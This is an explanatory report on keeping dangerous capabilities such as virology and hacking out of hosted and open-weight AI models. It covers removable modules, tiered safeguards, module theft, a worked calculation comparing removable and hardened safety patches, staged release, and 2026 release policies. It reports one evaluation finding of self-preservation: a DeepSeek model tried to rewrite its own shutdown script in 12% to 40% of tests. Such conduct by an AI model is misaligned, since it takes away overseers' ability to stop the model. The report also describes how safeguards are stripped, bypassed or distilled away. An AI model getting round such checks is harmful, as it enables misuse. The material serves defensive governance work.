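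A real attacker could use far more text than the 512 sequences. O'Brien and colleagues used nearly 600 times as much, and Shilov and colleagues found that 92 million tokens fully restored their masked model. Their models and tests were different, so these figures don't show how much text it would take to restore a GRAM model. But the virology text in the dual-use experiment came from a public archive of research papers, so an attacker seeking that kind of knowledge could train on more than half a million tokens.

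The small test may also make the scaling results look better than they are. Larger models resisted recovery better, but the attacker's text stayed at 512 sequences while the training data grew. Those sequences equaled about 1.3% of the text on each restricted subject at 800 million weights and about 0.2% at 5 billion. Roland and colleagues point out that this shrinking share is one reason to expect the trend.

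The models in these experiments also hadn't been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, as commercial models usually are. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, and they don't know whether such training would strengthen or weaken the separation. It might also affect whether the developer can restore the capability, because a module learns to work with a particular core. If later training changes the core while the module is absent, the two may no longer work together. The developer would have to test the restored model and perhaps retrain the module.

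Roland and colleagues think it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate the dangerous part of a subject from the useful part when the two overlap heavily. For example, removing a virology module from the public model also removes useful knowledge of virology, so a hospital that downloads that model loses the useful knowledge along with the dangerous.

### One hosted model with two sets of safeguards

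A provider that keeps its weights on its own servers can withhold a capability without removing it from the model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes two products that are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to everyone, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes.

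Anthropic's earlier announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explains how this worked in June 2026. When a question to Fable 5 touched on certain topics, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. These safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the safeguards in some areas and gave access to a small group of people who defend computer systems and run infrastructure.

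Here the provider can restore the capability by changing a customer's permissions, without training a module or checking that it fits. If the safeguards block too many harmless questions, the provider can adjust them for everyone. It can also judge each question separately instead of withholding a whole subject, so a biology student can still get help with most of the syllabus.

The drawback is that the knowledge remains in the model everyone uses, so a user can reach it by phrasing a request in a way that gets past the safeguards. With a GRAM module off, the model has much less of this knowledge to reach, although the user could still supply the missing information in the prompt. A provider could use both methods, with modules for the most dangerous subjects and safeguards for the rest.

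O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could also restore a capability by keeping sensitive documents in a database and letting the model consult them only for trusted users. This would work because a filtered model can use documents it has never seen, which is a weakness in an open-weight release. K would then be a collection of documents instead of weights, and the provider could correct it by editing a file.

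### If the missing part leaks

If a developer has published the core and someone steals a module, the protection for that subject is gone. When Roland and colleagues gradually raised a module's contribution from zero to one, the capability returned to the level of the ordinary model and general ability didn't change. They didn't simulate a theft, but anyone with the public core and the stolen module should be able to restore the capability the same way, with no training text and almost no computing.

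Modules are also easy to copy because they are small. In the 800-million-weight model, each one had 49 million weights, about 6% of the total, and would take less than 100 MB in a 16-bit format. A copied module works only with the core, but anyone can get the core because it is public.

The developer can't revoke a stolen module as a software company might revoke a stolen password, because the module contains the missing knowledge itself and the core can't check who attached it. The developer could train a new core that doesn't work with the old module, but people would keep their copies of the old core. The damage would at least be limited to one subject, since a stolen virology module would not restore the model's knowledge of cybersecurity.

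If the full weights leak, the thief gets the core and every module, which together amount to an ordinary model trained on everything. A thief who stole the weights of a hosted model like Fable 5.2 would also get its full capabilities. They wouldn't have to pass difficult questions to a weaker model, and they could fine-tune away any refusals in the weights, probably even if the model had been hardened with a method such as TAR or SEAM.

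If a developer keeps K, someone could steal it. A developer who only filters the data has less to protect, because no version of the model with the capability exists. Out of caution, O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release even the documents that their filter had removed.

A capability can also leak through people who have permission to use it. An approved customer of a hosted model never receives the module, but could save thousands of the model's answers and fine-tune the public core on them. The provider can watch for this and limit how many queries each customer makes.

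A provider can keep an unused module on a machine with no network connection. Once approved customers start using the module, the provider has to load it onto working servers, where a thief who can reach the core can probably reach the module too.

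## Choosing a design for hosted and downloadable models

Removable and hardened patches tend to fail in different ways. A faulty patch does harm until someone corrects it, which usually takes longer if the patch is hardened. A patch that an outsider strips from the model no longer prevents misuse, and this is more likely if the patch is removable. A rough calculation puts both harms on one scale:

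expected loss = (chance of a bad patch × harm per day × days until corrected) + (chance of stripping × harm from misuse)

The numbers below are invented, only to show how the parts of the sum interact. Suppose a patch has a 10% chance of being bad, a bad patch does 1 unit of harm a day, and misuse does 50 units of harm. The developer can correct a removable patch in 1 day and a hardened one in 30.

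Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone strips either patch from a hosted model, since outsiders can't reach the weights. On a downloadable model, suppose the chance is 95% for the removable patch and 80% for the hardened one. The developer of a downloadable model also has to wait for users to install a correction. If half the users of the removable patch install the correction after 1 day and half after 30, the average wait is 15.5 days.

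| Model and patch | Loss from a bad patch | Loss from misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, removable | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.01 × 50 = 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Hosted, hardened | 0.1 × 1 × 30 = 3.00 | 0.01 × 50 = 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Downloadable, removable | 0.1 × 1 × 15.5 = 1.55 | 0.95 × 50 = 47.50 | 49.05 |
| Downloadable, hardened | 0.1 × 1 × 30 = 3.00 | 0.80 × 50 = 40.00 | 43.00 |

With these numbers, the removable patch is better for the hosted model and the hardened patch is better for the downloadable one. Hardening the downloadable model's patch adds 1.45 units of loss from slower correction. It therefore pays only if it cuts the chance of stripping by more than

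1.45 ÷ 50 = 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points.

The example assumes a cut of 15 points. Independent tests of hardened models found a modest benefit in some cases and none in others, so a developer can't count on even 2.9 points.

Hardening the hosted model can't reduce the total loss. Misuse accounts for only 0.5 units, so even a perfect defence would save less than the 2.9 units that slower correction adds. The 30 days may be too pessimistic here, because a provider that kept the earlier checkpoint can go back to it within a day. Its loss would then be 0.6 with either patch, so hardening would still bring no benefit.

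The result for downloadable models depends heavily on the harm from misuse. If that harm is 5 units instead of 50, the total loss is 1.55 + 4.75 = 6.30 units with the removable patch and 3 + 4 = 7 with the hardened one, so the removable patch is better. The losses are equal when the harm from misuse is about 9.7 units.

The right figure for misuse is the harm that this release adds, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls its marginal risk. If people can already download an equally capable model without safeguards, removing the safeguards from another adds very little harm. A developer whose model is well behind the best open-weight models may therefore have little reason to harden it, even if the misuse would be serious.

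### What the sum leaves out

An estimate of the chance of stripping should account for everyone who might try. If ten attackers try independently and each has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. That person can then publish the stripped model for everyone else. A defence that stops most attackers may therefore protect the public much less than its success rate suggests.

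The sum also treats both patches as equally likely to be bad and ignores any loss of ability. Hardening has often made models less capable and more likely to refuse harmless requests. In the example, hardening the downloadable model saves 6.05 units. If it also makes the model less useful by just 0.02 units a day, the loss over a year is 7.3 units, which cancels the saving.

An expected loss doesn't show how bad the worst outcome is. A 1% chance of losing 5,000 units has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 50, but a society might reasonably do more to prevent the first. Refusals and misuse also harm different people. Patients and staff may suffer when a hospital's model refuses questions about overdoses, while the victims of misuse may never have heard of the model.

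The calculation compares patches, but it can't determine whether to publish a model. Although the downloadable model looks about 70 times worse than the hosted one, the calculation leaves out the benefits of letting people run and change a model themselves.

### Durable measures underneath, removable patches on top

A developer can use different designs for different rules. The right choice depends on the harm from misuse and the chance of a bad patch, which both vary from one danger to another.

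Misuse of a model to build biological weapons could be catastrophic, and few people would ever want to change a rule against helping with them. If misuse does 500 units of harm and the chance of a bad patch is 2%, hardening is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of stripping by more than 0.06 percentage points. Doctors and parents disagree about how a chatbot should discuss drug doses, and the developer will probably revise a rule on that subject. If misuse does 2 units of harm and the chance of a bad patch is 30%, hardening would have to cut the chance of stripping by more than 200 percentage points, which is impossible. These numbers are also invented, but moderate changes to them wouldn't close the gap between the two cases.

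This suggests a layered design, in which the developer uses its most durable measures for dangers that are severe and unlikely to change, and adds removable patches on top for rules that are disputed or temporary. At present the most durable measures seem to be those applied during the original training, such as filtering the data or confining knowledge of a subject to a module that the developer doesn't publish. A removable patch could be an adapter that adjusts refusals.

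The layers also make rollback safer. Suppose a hospital removes a refusal patch because it blocks legitimate questions about overdoses. Without the patch, an ordinary model may also explain how to grow a dangerous virus. If the developer had kept that knowledge out of the weights, the model would be able to answer the overdose questions but not the virus ones. The hospital could then attach its own patch, while a company running a homework helper for children kept the original.

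This works only for dangers that a developer can durably keep out of the weights. Hacking skills and tendencies such as rudeness are difficult to keep out. If a danger is severe and no durable measure exists for it, the developer's only remaining option is to keep the model hosted.

One objection is that the removable layer offers no protection against someone who has the weights. Tse and colleagues accept this for add-on safeguards such as filters, but argue that these still serve honest users by preventing accidental misuse and giving other developers a starting point for their own safety systems, and that they also deter unskilled attackers.

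That is a good reason to ship the removable layer, but not to count it as protection when deciding whether to publish. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 policy post by the AI company Thinking Machines, takes this position on refusals. A developer who follows this principle would assume the layer has been removed and ask whether the remaining model is safe enough to publish.

Even honest users may be slow to install a correction. Tse and colleagues point out that applications relying on the same few base models share any flaw that their developers haven't fixed, and can all fail in the same way. On a hosted model, the removable layer has neither problem, and a version counter can stop anyone from restoring an old patch without permission.

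### Staged release

A developer can publish a hosted model's weights later, but cannot recall them once they are published. In a staged release, the developer first hosts the model and tests it while it can still be withdrawn, and only then decides whether to publish the weights.

Thinking Machines describes several stages, each with a different purpose:

1. A small group of defenders gets to query the hosted model early, so that they can find weaknesses in their own systems and repair them.
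2. Vetted defenders fine-tune the hosted model to build tools that detect or block attacks.
3. Vetted safety researchers get access to the model's internals to study how it fails.
4. The public uses the model under monitoring, which may reveal patterns of misuse before the controls come off.
5. The company publishes the weights if the evidence supports it.

The company stresses that the stages needn't happen in a fixed order and don't automatically end in publication. At each step it would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". It might hold a model back until defences improve, then publish it.

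Running a hosted trial before releasing the downloadable model strengthens the case for hardening. Suppose the trial exposes four out of five bad patches, so that the chance of publishing one falls from 10% to 2%. The expected loss for the downloadable model is then 47.81 with a removable patch and 40.60 with a hardened one. Hardening reduces the loss if it cuts the chance of stripping by more than about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.9 without the trial. The developer can therefore use a removable patch during the trial, correct it as complaints come in, and harden the model only at the end, though it would have to test the hardened version too.

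The hosted trial does little to reduce the chance that someone will remove the safety patch once the weights are released. It may also miss the worst misuse, since someone with serious plans can wait for the weights instead of experimenting on a server that logs their activity. The developer has to remove the patch from its own model to find out what such a person could do with it.

Opinions also differ somewhat on how strictly to police fine-tuning on the hosted model. Thinking Machines, which sells a fine-tuning service, considers the provider's ability to keep its guardrails and cut off users an advantage. Casper and colleagues expect a developer preparing an open release not to restrict the training data, because it wants to see how people would really misuse the model. Both approaches are reasonable, but a developer who blocks harmful fine-tuning during the trial will learn less about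 what happens after publication.

Casper and colleagues also discuss a stage in which the developer publishes part of the model and keeps the rest on its server. The user's computer and the server have to exchange data for every token, which makes the model slower. Attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, and nobody yet knows how much of a large model a developer would have to hide to prevent this. A developer could also lock a model to special hardware, or encrypt it so that it runs only on inputs that the developer has encrypted. But current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, far fewer than modern chatbots have.

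The hosted stage can be very short. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Eleven days would be enough to notice a fault as conspicuous as GPT-4o's flattery, but would leave little time to correct it, harden the model again and repeat the tests. Setting the publication date in advance also suggests that Moonshot would publish the weights unless something went badly wrong, whereas Thinking Machines wants evidence before each step.

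Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model more cautiously in August 2026. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, offer it as an example of good practice. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then other users got hosted access, and the company published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Anthropic argued in a late September report that GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic sells competing closed models, so neither company is a neutral judge. But the dispute shows that a developer can complete every stage and still make a decision others consider dangerous, because the stages don't determine how much risk is acceptable.

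### What the recent proposals recommend

Several proposals from 2026 try to define how much risk is acceptable. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards or fine-tunes the model for harm, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. The developer should not publish a model that crosses a red line, such as a specified level of help with biological weapons, until reassessing it.

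Tse and colleagues set lower thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A hosted model can be somewhat more capable before it becomes too dangerous, because the provider's monitoring and access controls reduce some of the risk. For an open-weight model, the developer has to judge how capable a well-resourced team could make it by fine-tuning. The threshold also depends on how well society can cope, so a model might be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable once more organisations have repaired their software. Tse and colleagues give no formula for weighing these factors and rely on overall judgement.

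The Chinese developer DeepSeek published its own policy on 3 December 2026. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company approves hosted service and open weights separately, so it may judge a model safe enough to host but not to publish. It assesses the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. In each area, it compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models.

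| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model but below leading closed models | Comparison with red lines, safety measures, tests without outside filters, committee approval |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Committee approval, and a documented margin of safety below the red lines |

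According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a Chinese news report on DeepSeek's policy, the company prefers safety measures for L2 models that keep working after release, and considers releasing these models in stages. Measures such as data filtering would suit that policy better than removable patches, at least for the more capable models.

DeepSeek tests a model without its server's filters before publishing the weights. Testing only the hosted version can understate how often a model behaves unsafely without those filters. In a recent evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters and in 40% without them.

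刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can also invite outside experts. 刘 doubts that companies will always keep safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. The policy relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the company has followed its rules.

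The proposals differ most in what they compare a model with. DeepSeek's tiers are relative to published models, so the threshold rises whenever anyone publishes a stronger one. A model that would have needed a red-line analysis in June might be L1 in December because a rival had released something more dangerous. This makes sense for marginal risk, but many releases that each add a little risk can add a lot in total. Tse and colleagues warn about this and want developers to review the cumulative trend. Their red lines also apply to every model, regardless of how many similar ones people can already download.

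*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Other leading open-weight models did about as well, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Each of these developers could argue that its model added little to what was already available.

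Thinking Machines used a comparison of this kind when it published its Inkling models. Four outside organisations tested the models, and the company fine-tuned its own versions to comply with harmful requests. These versions were no more useful for weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models, so the company concluded that publishing the weights would add no material risk. It acknowledges that this reasoning will have to change as its models approach the frontier, and it hasn't yet decided what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next.

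*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) had earlier proposed an intermediate tier in which only approved researchers may download the weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict who can use their records. This would let researchers study and modify a model that is too risky for the public, but each copy they download could leak. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some models may never be safe enough to publish. DeepSeek, by contrast, presents its policy as a way to keep publishing open weights, though it would hold back a model whose remaining risk it judged unacceptable.

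Few developers have done the testing that these proposals call for. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of their proposed evaluation standards, and most met none. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it for harm. Inkling is a later example, so the practice may be spreading.

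### The case for openness

Most of these proposals begin by defending open weights. *Media Monitor* cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument is that open models prevent a great concentration of power. If a few companies host all the capable models, they decide what everyone else may ask and can cut off anyone. Open weights also let a hospital keep patient records on its own computers and outsiders check a developer's claims.

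Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of people whom commercial providers might never have served. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on their phones without a signal. The proposals above would have little effect on either, because they restrict only the most capable models. Tse and colleagues deliberately limit their framework to those few models. The argument about power is harder to answer by limiting restrictions in this way, because the most capable models confer the most power.

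Openness helps safety research too. Thinking Machines argues that people only know how shallow refusal training is because researchers could examine open weights, and most of the experiments on removing safeguards used open models. Defenders also benefit, as the team that won a US government contest to find and repair software flaws had fine-tuned a model for the task.

Users of open models can also correct a bad patch without waiting for the developer. The provider of a hosted model can roll back a patch quickly, but only if it agrees that something is wrong. If it decides that refusing a nurse's questions is correct, the nurse can't undo the patch. The calculation assumes that the developer recognises its mistakes, so it somewhat understates this advantage of open weights.

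### What to measure before choosing

A developer can replace the invented numbers with measurements, although some will remain rough. The most useful first measurement is how much more the model can do, once its safeguards are stripped, than models people can already download. To find out, the developer should fine-tune a copy for harm, using the skill and computing power of a professional team. If the stripped model adds little, a removable patch is probably the better choice. If it crosses a red line, no existing patch justifies publishing the weights, and the developer should keep the model hosted or withhold the dangerous part.

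For models between these extremes, the developer needs to know by how much hardening reduces the chance of stripping. The developer should attack the hardened and ordinary versions with the same budget, repeat each attack several times, and compare the best result against each version. Ideally, people who didn't build the defence would run these tests. The developer also has to measure how much ability the hardened version loses and how many harmless requests it refuses, particularly requests that resemble the forbidden ones.

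The time needed to correct a patch is easier to measure, and developers can measure it before anything goes wrong. A provider can time a practice rollback on its own servers, including the tests on the restored model. The developer of an open-weight model can time a full correction from its private checkpoint, including repeating the hardening. It can also use download counts for earlier updates to estimate how quickly users install them, though these counts miss copies shared elsewhere.

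A developer can roughly estimate how often a new patch will be faulty from its record with past patches. A developer with no such record can run the patch on a hosted model first and count the corrections it needs. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training, the tools a model can use or the way it is released. A developer who moves a model from hosted service to open weights should therefore remeasure the chance that someone will strip out the patch, even if the weights haven't changed.
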